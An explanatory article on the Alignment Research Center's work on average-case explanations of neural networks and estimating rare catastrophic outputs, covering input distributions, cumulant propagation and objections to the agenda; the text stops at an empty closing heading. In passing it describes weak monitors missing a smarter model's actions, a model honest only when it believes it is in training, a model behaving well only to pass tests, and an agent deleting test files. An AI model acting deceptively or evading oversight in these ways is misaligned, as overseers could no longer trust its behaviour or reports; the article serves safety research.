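# Which input distribution defines an average-case explanation of a model

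## What an average-case explanation of a model is

An average-case explanation of a neural network is an account of the network's structure that predicts its average behaviour over inputs from a stated source. It does not guarantee anything about any single input. A developer might want to know how often a chatbot answers wrongly, or how often a coding agent deletes files it should have left alone. The developer could run the model many times and count. An average-case explanation should give the same number from the network's weights and the way they work together. Much of the research on these explanations comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to detect and correct AI systems whose behaviour departs from what people intended.

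Averaging over inputs requires choosing an input distribution, which sets how likely each input is. The same network can have a tiny failure rate under one distribution and a large one under another.

### The quantity to predict

The average depends on a model, an input distribution and a property of interest. The model $M$ is a function that takes an input $x$, such as a user's request, and returns an output $M(x)$. The input distribution $D$ assigns a probability to every possible input. The property of interest assigns a number to each output. During training, this is usually the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For safety questions, ARC uses a catastrophe detector $C$, a function that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not.

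The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* introduces the detector $C$ through an imaginary engineering assistant. The input is a project description, the output is an action that the assistant recommends, and $C$ flags any action that would lead to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. "Catastrophic" means behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not count.

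The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector made of several language models that investigate each output at length. Running such a slow detector on everything the assistant produces in daily use could take far too much compute, which is why there is interest in estimating the failure rate beforehand. Nobody yet knows how to build a detector that reliably catches catastrophes and still lets a useful model through. If the detector is a weak but trusted model, it might fail to recognise what a smarter model has done. ARC hopes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason.

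Given all three ingredients, the target is the expectation

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))].$$

Since $C$ takes only the values 0 and 1, this is the probability that an input from $D$ leads to a catastrophic output. If there are finitely many possible inputs, it is the sum of $D(x)$ over every $x$ for which the detector returns 1. The model and the detector determine which inputs are included in the sum, and $D$ gives their weights.

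An average-case explanation in ARC's sense concerns the average over inputs, but some researchers average over a model's outputs for a single input. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so one prompt can produce many different outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) holds the prompt fixed and estimates the probability of a bad output across them, though it acknowledges that risk in deployment may also involve an average over inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) switches off the model's randomness, so that all the chance comes from the input distribution $D$.

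### Failures too rare to count

When failures are common, a few thousand runs are enough to estimate how often they happen. Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in a feasible number of samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* formally defines the problem as efficiently estimating the probability that $C(M(x)) = 1$ for $x$ drawn from $D$, where $D$ can be any distribution that can be formally specified. If that probability is much smaller than one over the number of samples, sampling will almost always find no cases, whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

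Rates like these matter because people use the models so much. Over a billion requests, a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ still means about a hundred failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives the range from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ as an example of rates at which naive sampling becomes infeasible.

Knowledge of structure can make up for the missing samples. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a method working from structure can do at least as well as random sampling for the same computing time. The Center gives a deliberately simple example. Suppose $C$ fires only if three conditions hold at once, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent over $D$. Then $C$ fires with probability $10^{-18}$. Measuring the three rates separately takes roughly three million samples, while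 a direct count would need about $10^{18}$. This reduction in samples depends on independence over $D$. Under another distribution, the three conditions might each still hold for one input in a million but always occur together. The true rate would then be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher, with the same model and the same detector.

### Why settle for less than a proof

A worst-case guarantee would remove this dependence on $D$. If someone proved that $C(M(x)) = 0$ for every possible $x$, the expectation would be zero under any distribution. So it matters why ARC has given up on proofs for large networks.

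Proofs exist for small models. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses a project in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) on an algorithmic task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The brute-force proof checks every input, so it is very long but gives the tightest possible bound. The trivial proof takes one line and shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Other proofs fall between these extremes by using some of the network's structure, and the best available bound gets looser as the proofs get shorter.

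ARC attributes the looseness to incidental interactions between parts of a network. Two components may interact slightly and to no purpose, but a proof still has to bound the interaction at its worst, and the error terms accumulate. This reflects a more general difficulty in proving that structure is absent. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be 0, only because nothing seems to favour any digit, and a proof appears to be out of reach. A proof that a large network contains no mechanism for causing harm in some unusual circumstance would have to rule out every such mechanism, including those nobody has thought of.

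A heuristic explanation is a formal but defeasible argument, meaning that further information can overturn its conclusion. It assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out structure linking them. For example, one treats the digits of π as random and estimates that each digit appears a tenth of the time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) states this default as a rule: with no information about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ is $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. The paper compares a heuristic estimator with a proof verifier, which takes a statement and a purported proof and returns no verdict if the proof is invalid. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, possibly empty, and always returns a best guess.

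Such guesses can be very good. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask how many primes lie between $e^N$ and $e^N + 1000N$ when $N$ is a billion. About one in a billion numbers of that size is prime, and the interval holds a trillion numbers, so the estimate is 1,000. They are confident that the true count is between 500 and 2,000, though proving even that may require checking the interval by brute force.

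They can also be completely wrong. If we apply the same reasoning to pairs of consecutive numbers, treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+1$ is prime" as independent, we conclude that, with probability 1, both numbers are prime in infinitely many pairs. But one number in each pair is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues use this example to point out that the probabilities from a heuristic argument leave out the chance that somebody has overlooked a connection.

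The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that average-case explanation is more tractable than proof because it doesn't require ruling out all hidden structure, which is usually hopeless. One can assume there is none, which takes no work, then look for exceptions and revise the estimate as they turn up. On the small transformer, ARC reports heuristic estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. This is encouraging, but it is only one model, and the comparison slightly favors the estimates because they can err in either direction and lack the guarantee of a proven lower bound.

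ARC proposes judging a heuristic explanation by surprise accounting, which adds how much the explanation assumes to how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation, both measured in bits. Its worked example is a circuit with eight input bits that always outputs TRUE. Without any explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs adds one bit of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half reduces it to 23 bits, and the explanation is then also a proof. The total gives all 256 inputs equal weight, which already amounts to choosing a distribution.

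The hard part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme is now the search for structure. ARC's explanations would be formal objects for an algorithm to read. They could be as large as the network and just as opaque to a person, whereas most interpretability research aims for some human understanding. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposes searching for the explanation in parallel with training the network, but concedes that there is no simple intuitive story for why the search should be tractable. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives less than even odds that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour by training. The same essay says that nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems by analysing how the model works, although anyone can measure the rate by testing it.

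### One circuit, three distributions

A circuit small enough to check by hand shows what the choice of $D$ does to an explanation. Take three bits and the formula

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3),$$

where $\wedge$ means AND. The output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. If the bits are fair and independent, that happens for one of the eight possible inputs, so the average output is 1/8.

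Mean propagation, the simplest heuristic estimate, carries the average value of each wire forward through the circuit and multiplies at every AND gate. Each inner gate gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the final gate gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The Alignment Research Center uses this circuit to show how the method goes wrong. The bit $x_2$ feeds both inner gates, so their outputs tend to agree, but multiplying their averages is correct only if the outputs are independent. Accounting for the reuse means counting $x_2$ once, which gives the correct value of 1/8.

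(The mistake can run the other way. In a slightly larger circuit that Christiano and colleagues work through, the same gate-by-gate method gives 30/64 where the truth is 2/8, again because two gates share an input.)

If the circuit stays the same but each bit is now 1 with probability 0.9, still independently, the true value is 0.9³ = 0.729 and mean propagation gives 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, about a tenth too low. In general, when each bit is 1 with probability $p$, the true value is $p^3$ and the estimate is $p^4$, so the estimate is too small by a factor of $1/p$, which is 100 at $p = 0.01$. How much the same oversight about the circuit matters therefore depends on the input distribution, and the relative error is largest when the event is rare.

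Finally, suppose one fair coin flip sets all three bits to 1 or all three to 0. The output is then 1 with probability 1/2. Each bit still averages 1/2, so mean propagation still gives 1/16.

| Distribution of the bits | True average | Mean propagation | With the reuse of $x_2$ pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, independent | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 1 with probability 0.9, independent | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
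| Fair, always equal | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

In the last row, knowing about $x_2$ closes only part of the gap. The circuit has not changed, so the remaining factor of four comes from the correlation in the inputs, which studying the gates would not reveal. A worst-case claim about the circuit, such as that the output is never 1 when $x_2$ is 0, holds in all three rows.

### Where the inputs might come from

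For a real model, there are three main candidates for $D$. The first is the training data, which the developer already has. The second is the deployment traffic, meaning the requests that people and programs send once the model is in use. This traffic determines how much harm occurs, but nobody has it in advance. The third is inputs that an adversary chooses to make the model fail. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team, a group whose job is to provoke failures, as a process that generates inputs and so defines a distribution.

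According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, researchers usually state the matching sampling principle for well-defined distributions that are easy to sample, but the distribution they care about most looks more like "plausible inputs for GPT-6". The question is which distribution an average-case explanation should be about, and how much of the explanation still holds when the inputs come from a different one. Complexity theorists also have to decide which averages are worth studying, and they often restrict themselves to samplable distributions, which are those an efficient randomized algorithm can draw from. That restriction might offer a principled way to choose.

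## How the input distribution enters the calculation

A mechanistic estimator predicts a network's average output from the network's weights, without assuming that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. The main technique so far starts from a few summary statistics of the inputs, calculates how each layer changes them, and takes the average from the statistics at the last layer. No individual input is run through the network. The input distribution $D$ determines the starting statistics. It also affects the calculation at every layer, because the method replaces part of the layer with a simpler function that is accurate only for the values $D$ tends to produce there.

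### From input statistics to an average output

The summary statistics are cumulants. A variable's first cumulant is its mean, and the second-order cumulants of several variables are their variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, for which they are all zero. For two variables,

$$\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j] = \kappa[X_i]\,\kappa[X_j] + \kappa[X_i, X_j].$$

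The first term on the right is the estimate we get by presuming independence, and the covariance corrects it. The formula for more variables sums one term for each way of sorting them into groups. Leaving out the high-order cumulants therefore means presuming that a large group of variables has no relationship beyond those within its smaller subgroups.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function, the activation function, to each number separately. Its method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to a chosen order $K$. With $K=2$, this becomes covariance propagation, which treats the values at each layer as jointly Gaussian.

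The inputs in the paper come from $\mathcal{N}(0, I_n)$, so they are $n$ independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The calculation therefore starts with means of 0, the identity matrix as the covariance, and zeros for all higher cumulants. The matrix step is exact at second order. If the inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $z = Wx$ has mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$, whatever the shape of the distribution. Higher cumulants work the same way, with one copy of $W$ for each index. The activation step is approximate. The method alternates the two steps until it reaches the output, then returns the estimated mean.

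A unit's average output can change with the correlation between its inputs, even when its weights and the distribution of each input taken alone stay the same. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a unit compute $z = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and then output $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs have correlation $\rho$, the variance of $z$ is $1+\rho$ and the average output is $0.399\sqrt{1+\rho}$. The average is 0.399 for independent inputs, 0.564 for identical inputs, and 0 when each input is the negative of the other.

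### One ReLU unit

The activation function in that example is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. When $z$ comes from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output has an exact formula,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard Gaussian and $\Phi$ is the probability that it falls below a given value. This gives 0.399 for $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, 1.083 for $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$ and 0.00038 for $\mathcal{N}(-3,1)$. Moving the mean of $z$ from 0 to −3 cuts the average output about a thousandfold.

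For a single unit the formula is all one needs. A network is harder, because the next layer depends on how hundreds of units vary together, and ReLU has a kink that makes those joint statistics awkward to compute. Polynomials are much easier. The Alignment Research Center therefore swaps ReLU for the polynomial with the smallest mean squared error, on the assumption that $z$ is Gaussian with the mean and variance estimated so far. (This is the same as keeping the first few terms of the function's Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials adapted to the Gaussian.) Under $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ the best quadratic is

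$$0.1995 + 0.5z + 0.1995z^2.$$

The quadratic depends on the distribution used to fit it. The one fitted under $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ equals about 0.49 at $z=-3$, where ReLU equals 0. This error hardly matters under $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, because $z$ falls below −3 only about once in 740 draws, but under $\mathcal{N}(-3,1)$ half of all draws fall there.

| Distribution of $z$ | True mean of ReLU | Mean of the quadratic fitted under $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ |
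|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$ | 1.083 | 1.098 |
| $\mathcal{N}(-3,1)$ | 0.00038 | 0.69 |
| −1 or +1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.399 |

The old fit has an error of under 2% when the mean moves to 1, but it overshoots by a factor of about 1,800 when the mean moves to −3. An estimator that recomputes the quadratic for $\mathcal{N}(-3,1)$ gets exactly 0.00038, so the mistake is avoidable if someone notices that the distribution has changed. If an explanation stores the polynomial without the distribution it was fitted to, its user can't tell from it that the fit no longer applies.

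Refitting does not improve the estimate in the last row, because a fair choice between −1 and +1 has mean 0 and variance 1, just like $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. A method that tracks only mean and variance cannot distinguish the two distributions. They first differ in the fourth cumulant, which is −2 for the fair choice and 0 for the Gaussian. Including it moves the estimate from 0.399 to 0.432, about a third of the way to the true value.

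Such a distribution can easily arise inside a network. In a wide network with random weights and independent inputs, each $z$ is the sum of many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so it is close to Gaussian. Suppose instead that one coin flip sets all $n$ inputs to +1 or all of them to −1. Each input still has mean 0 and variance 1, but each $z$ in the first layer now takes one of two opposite values. Covariance propagation then underestimates each first-layer unit's average output by a fifth, however wide the network is.

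Width also keeps the errors small in a second way that depends on the inputs. Wu and colleagues note that when the inputs come from $\mathcal{N}(0,I_n)$, the covariance between two different units is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its powers shrink quickly and the method can drop them. A unit's covariance with itself does not shrink with width, and neither does the error from truncating it. They handle this by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself, which makes the Gaussian variances exact for $K=2$. They also track one extra number when $K$ is odd. With both adjustments, the mean squared error fell in proportion to $1/n^K$ at large widths, whereas without them it stopped falling as the network got wider. With the coin-flip inputs, even the covariances between different units would not shrink with width.

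### The matching sampling principle

Under the matching sampling principle, a mechanistic estimate should be as accurate as random sampling that takes the same time. To estimate an average by sampling, one runs the model on $N$ random inputs. This takes $N$ times as long as one run, and the expected squared error is the output's variance divided by $N$. In the principle, $N$ is written as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

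In the version that the Alignment Research Center is willing to defend, the model $M_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and takes two inputs, a context $c$ and an ordinary input $x$. (Here $M_\theta$ stands for the network and the catastrophe detector together.) For every architecture there should be an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ at most proportional in length to $\theta$, so that for every $\varepsilon$ the estimator runs in time

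$$O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$$

and its error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

Both $c$ and $x$ are uniformly random bit strings. This still allows for structured inputs, such as pictures of animals, because $M_\theta$ could contain a generative model that turns the random bits into them.

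The last requirement is that the estimator be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. In ARC's example, an estimator runs a model on a hundred of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. If it has an explanation that predicts an average of 0 and reveals nothing else, it should count the hundred inputs it has checked, draw no conclusion from them about the rest, and return $100/2^n$. Sampling would return 1. The value $100/2^n$ depends on $D$, because each input has weight $1/2^n$ only under the uniform distribution. If those hundred inputs made up 90% of the traffic, the same runs would justify an answer of 0.9.

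ARC added the context $c$ to close a loophole. Its first version of the principle had only $x$, so the explanation could satisfy every condition by stating the average for the estimator to copy, without explaining anything about the model. With a random context, the explanation has to help answer many questions, and it is too short to list all the answers. ARC cannot require accuracy in every context, because $c$ might encode an arbitrary computer program, and an explanation written before $c$ is known could not describe how that program works.

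The principle averages over inputs $x$ and contexts $c$, each with its own distribution. The average over $x$ is the quantity to predict. The average over $c$ applies to the error, so an estimator can meet the bound and still be badly wrong in a few contexts. A "train and explain" version addresses the problem of finding the explanation. A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into parameters, and an explaining algorithm $E$ uses the same seed to produce the explanation, in time proportional to the training time. The bound then also averages over $s$, so it covers a typical training run but allows the explanation to fail for an occasional one.

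The bound is weak for rare failures. If a model fails with probability $p$, the variance of the detector's output is about $p$, so the bound allows a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2 p$. Always answering 0 gives a squared error of $p^2$, which is within the bound when $p$ is below about $\varepsilon^2$, or one over the number of samples. With a budget of a million samples, an estimator that always answered 0 would therefore match sampling on every failure rate below about one in a million. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere will do far better on models with a lot of structure, which it expects trained networks to have, but the bound does not imply this improvement.

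### Independence as a claim about the inputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses about three million samples to estimate that three one-in-a-million conditions all hold together with probability $10^{-18}$. This estimate is correct only if the conditions are independent over $D$. They can be dependent even if they almost never occur together. Suppose one request in ten thousand comes from an unusual source, such as a group of specialists, and that on those requests each condition holds one time in a hundred, independently of the others. On all other requests, none of the conditions holds. Each condition then has an overall rate of $10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}$, as in ARC's example. But all three hold together at a rate of $10^{-4} \times (10^{-2})^3 = 10^{-10}$, a hundred million times the estimate, because combining the two groups of requests makes the conditions dependent even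 though they are independent within each group.

The three million samples would almost certainly not reveal this. Even any given pair of the conditions holds together in only about one in a hundred million requests, so the expected number of samples where both hold is 0.03. Finding the problem requires knowing something about where the requests come from.

### What ARC has estimated, and on which inputs

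*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) describes the Alignment Research Center's first empirical test, which was to estimate how often small transformer language models with one, two or four layers would output a particular token (a word or a fragment of one). The team formally specified eight input distributions. One consisted of random hexadecimal characters, another of random English words, and another of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. In all eight, the token at each position was independent of the others, so the "English" inputs were strings of unrelated words.

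For each distribution, the team chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They had measured these probabilities with many more samples than the roughly 65,000 model runs each method was then allowed. With that many runs, plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which draws inputs from a second distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under $D$, then

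$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

The distribution enters here through the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, so the method needs a formula for $p(x)$. Such a formula exists for random hexadecimal strings but not for the things people type into a chatbot. One version of the method chose each token separately, using gradients to indicate which tokens make the target more likely. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could account for interactions between tokens.

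The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the activation just before the model produces its output for each of $n$ inputs from $D$. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then yields $n^2$ synthetic activations, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. With 65,000 real samples, there are over four billion combinations, so the method can assign a probability to an output that none of the real samples produced. The simpler method fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

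Both versions of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the Gaussian fit. The Gaussian fit was barely better than giving the best constant answer. The gradient version of importance sampling did better on the smaller models and the random walk version on the larger ones. Each method's performance also varied a fair amount across the eight input distributions. The result was disappointing for the approach ARC cared about most, although Quadratic Logit Decomposition and the Gaussian fit still improved on plain sampling.

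ARC kept its preference for extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. Its counterexample is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is hopeless, but one can estimate the probability easily by treating the hash as random. (This works only if $D$ is spread over enough inputs. If $D$ always produced the same input, the probability of a given hash would be 0 or 1.)

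According to the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved to theory and to simpler models with random weights. Others have continued to work with language models, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

The first problem the Alignment Research Center (ARC) solved under the new principle was estimating the volume shared by $k$ random half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros. ARC builds up a polynomial approximation one half-space at a time and takes its exact average. The best approximation is the one with the smallest squared error when $x$ is uniform on the unit sphere, so it again depends on the input distribution. The half-spaces also come from a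 distribution, and ARC has no general solution when their directions follow a general Gaussian instead of a uniform distribution. In 2025, ARC described related algorithms for random logical formulas and for the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s, but had not yet finished the write-up.

The next case was random MLPs, for which Wu and colleagues give a full proof. Their networks have width $n$, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights. Sampling reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, and the basic form of cumulant propagation takes time of the same order. A version that stores the high-order cumulants more compactly is faster by a factor of $n$, taking time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$. The method estimates one particular network's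 average output over random inputs, but its accuracy guarantee is an average over random networks.

The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 units wide. At that width, the compact versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once the method tracked cumulants up to fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often lose in running time, which ARC attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

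The rare-event results matter more for safety. The team replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that fires only when its input exceeds 3, making the average output a small probability. Cumulant propagation, using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples, had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities a hundred times too small for those samples to detect. It was more accurate than every competing method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too small. These results are much better evidence for mechanistic estimation than the 2024 experiment, but they come from untrained networks with inputs chosen for mathematical convenience.

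Depth remains a problem even on those inputs. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the company AIcrowd opened a contest to estimate the average output of random MLPs, again with inputs from $\mathcal{N}(0,I_n)$. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's methods break down as depth grows, and predicts that the best algorithms will avoid sampling altogether. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase, on networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of sampling. The second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to give cumulant propagation a better chance. One contestant, 504aldo, claims in *Everything we tried* a place around tenth with third-order cumulant propagation, using a quarter of the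 permitted compute.

The calculation is less developed for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained and the inputs are still Gaussian. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because training can make high-order cumulants the largest ones. Its alternative uses a set of polynomial coefficients, supplied as advice, to write each cumulant of the output as an infinite sum. The center thinks an algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside the network, but it had not yet found an efficient way to compute the sum. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* makes the same point about cumulant propagation for trained networks in general, and compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with the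 harder inductive step still to be done.

Trained transformers, the models people worry about, add a further obstacle. In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, Kuang and Lin (2026) derive exact means and covariances for Gaussian values passing through a layer, but their derivation does not cover softmax, which determines how much each token in a transformer attends to the others. They describe that case as apparently still open.

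Wu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues (2022) with using covariance propagation to train small networks on real inputs, in tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, with separate input statistics for each class of image. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of handwritten digits, so these statistics have to come from examples. Wu and colleagues say that one of the key remaining challenges is to extend their methods to distributions known only through samples.

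## Taking the training data as the distribution

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its loss on the training inputs, so most of the structure in the finished network is there because it helped with those inputs. The training data is therefore an obvious candidate for $D$, and the developer already has it.

The developer has also already measured the training loss, and can ask why it is low without first defining a catastrophe. This question suits the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan to build the explanation as the network trains, because starting from the finished weights could be hopeless in the worst case. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so that no efficient observer learns more from reading the code than from running it, and someone might scramble a network's weights in the same way. An algorithm that follows the training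 can record each fact as the network learns it. If the network learns that a refrigerant damages the ozone layer, an estimate of the harm from the network's advice can include that fact even if no human knows it.

The developer already knows the training loss, so an explanation of it is useful because it shows why the loss is low. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, argues that someone who understood why a model predicts well on the training set could also predict when it would stop doing so. His example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. An honest model could have the same average loss on the training data, so only the mechanism behind that loss distinguishes the two.

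### Three meanings of "the training data"

"The training data" can mean a finite list of $N$ examples, each with weight $1/N$. We can then compute any average exactly by running the model on the whole list. Any input missing from the list has probability zero, and every failure rate is a multiple of $1/N$. With ten billion examples, no failure can have a rate between 0 and $10^{-10}$, so low probability estimation is of little use. A network that had memorised every answer would have a perfect loss on the list. The correct explanation would be that it memorised them, which would not help us predict its answer to a new question.

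More often, people mean the unknown distribution that the training examples came from. It includes inputs that nobody collected, which is what we want, but nobody can write it down. For internet text, this distribution is partly a fiction, because there is only one internet and we can't sample another. Learning about the distribution from examples requires some assumption about which distributions are plausible.

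The phrase can also mean everything the model sees over the course of training, and that changes. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces outputs and a scoring process rewards the better ones. A model that works in many steps then reads its own earlier outputs as part of its later inputs, so the input distribution depends on the weights $\theta$:

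$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_\theta}[C(M_\theta(x))].$$

Suppose a coding agent works in sessions of 50 steps and has a 1% chance of deleting a test file at each step. About 40% of its sessions will include a deletion. If training cuts the chance to 0.1% per step, only about 5% will. An explanation finished halfway through training would give a lot of weight to what the agent does after deleting a test file, which the final agent rarely does.

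AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, is the extreme case. The Alignment Research Center points out that it has no training set, and that a short program plus a random seed is in principle enough to reproduce everything about it. The program needs only the rules of the games and the learning algorithm. Language models are trained on a mixture of pre-training text from the outside world and reinforcement learning inputs that come partly from the model's own computation.

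The order of the training stages is also a problem. David Matolcsi, who worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, notes that pre-training probably still uses most of the compute, so the explanation has to begin there. It would first explain why the model predicts text well, and would have to be general enough to be adapted, after fine-tuning, to explain whatever behaviour people care about. He finds this daunting. A company might also keep building on a base model it trained years earlier without recording the structure. His understanding was that ARC thought this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

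### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi's main objection, published in 2025 after he left ARC, concerns the facts a model learns from the world. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its agenda. If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it continues with "Obama". The reason lies in an election, the politics that led to it, and earlier history, none of which is in the network. The network has only learned that one word usually followed the other in the training text. An explanation has to accept such facts, called empirical regularities, as brute facts.

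An explanation that may contain brute facts needs some limit on them. Suppose a model behaves well in every test in which the prompt asks it to. An explanation could accept that as an empirical regularity too, but it would then be useless for safety, because it would fit a model that behaves well only to pass the tests equally well. Matolcsi saw no principled line between regularities like this one and those an explanation can safely leave unexplained. According to him, ARC did not intend to draw one. It hoped that a good measure of explanation quality would make the search algorithm use its limited compute on the facts that mattered, a problem he calls capacity allocation.

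He doubts that such a measure exists, and his best argument is an example about gravity. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory connecting them. An explanation of its behaviour needs both facts, and by most intuitive standards it would be better if it derived both from a single law. But a search that got credit for this could spend its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned. The Alignment Research Center would accept a search that uses as much compute as the training, and considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. Finding explanations that the model hasn't learned could take far more compute than that, and the search might run out before it reached anything related to deception.

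Matolcsi thinks restricting the search to the model's own thinking wouldn't help much. One probably can't separate a model's thinking from its knowledge of the world, and its thinking may be full of oddities that it can't explain either, as human psychology is. Working backwards from a catastrophe detector might show which parts of the model matter, but he says ARC had no actual plan for doing this.

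Tools make the boundary even harder to place. If a model solves problems by running Python code or searching the web, its success rate depends on how Python works and what is on the web, and the weights contain only part of that information. ARC thought it could hope, at best, for an explanation that contains as much of this information as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with explaining the actual success rate, rather than the rate implied by the model's information.

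Around the time Matolcsi left, one of ARC's main goals was to explain small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, largely to postpone dealing with empirical regularities. Both the network and the task are algorithms, so how often they agree on a formally specified distribution is a purely mathematical question. Matolcsi accepts this as a warm-up but fears that it skips the hard part. An ARC researcher who first disagreed later conceded that any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from empirical data, so no realistic application can avoid empirical regularities.

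### Christiano's reply

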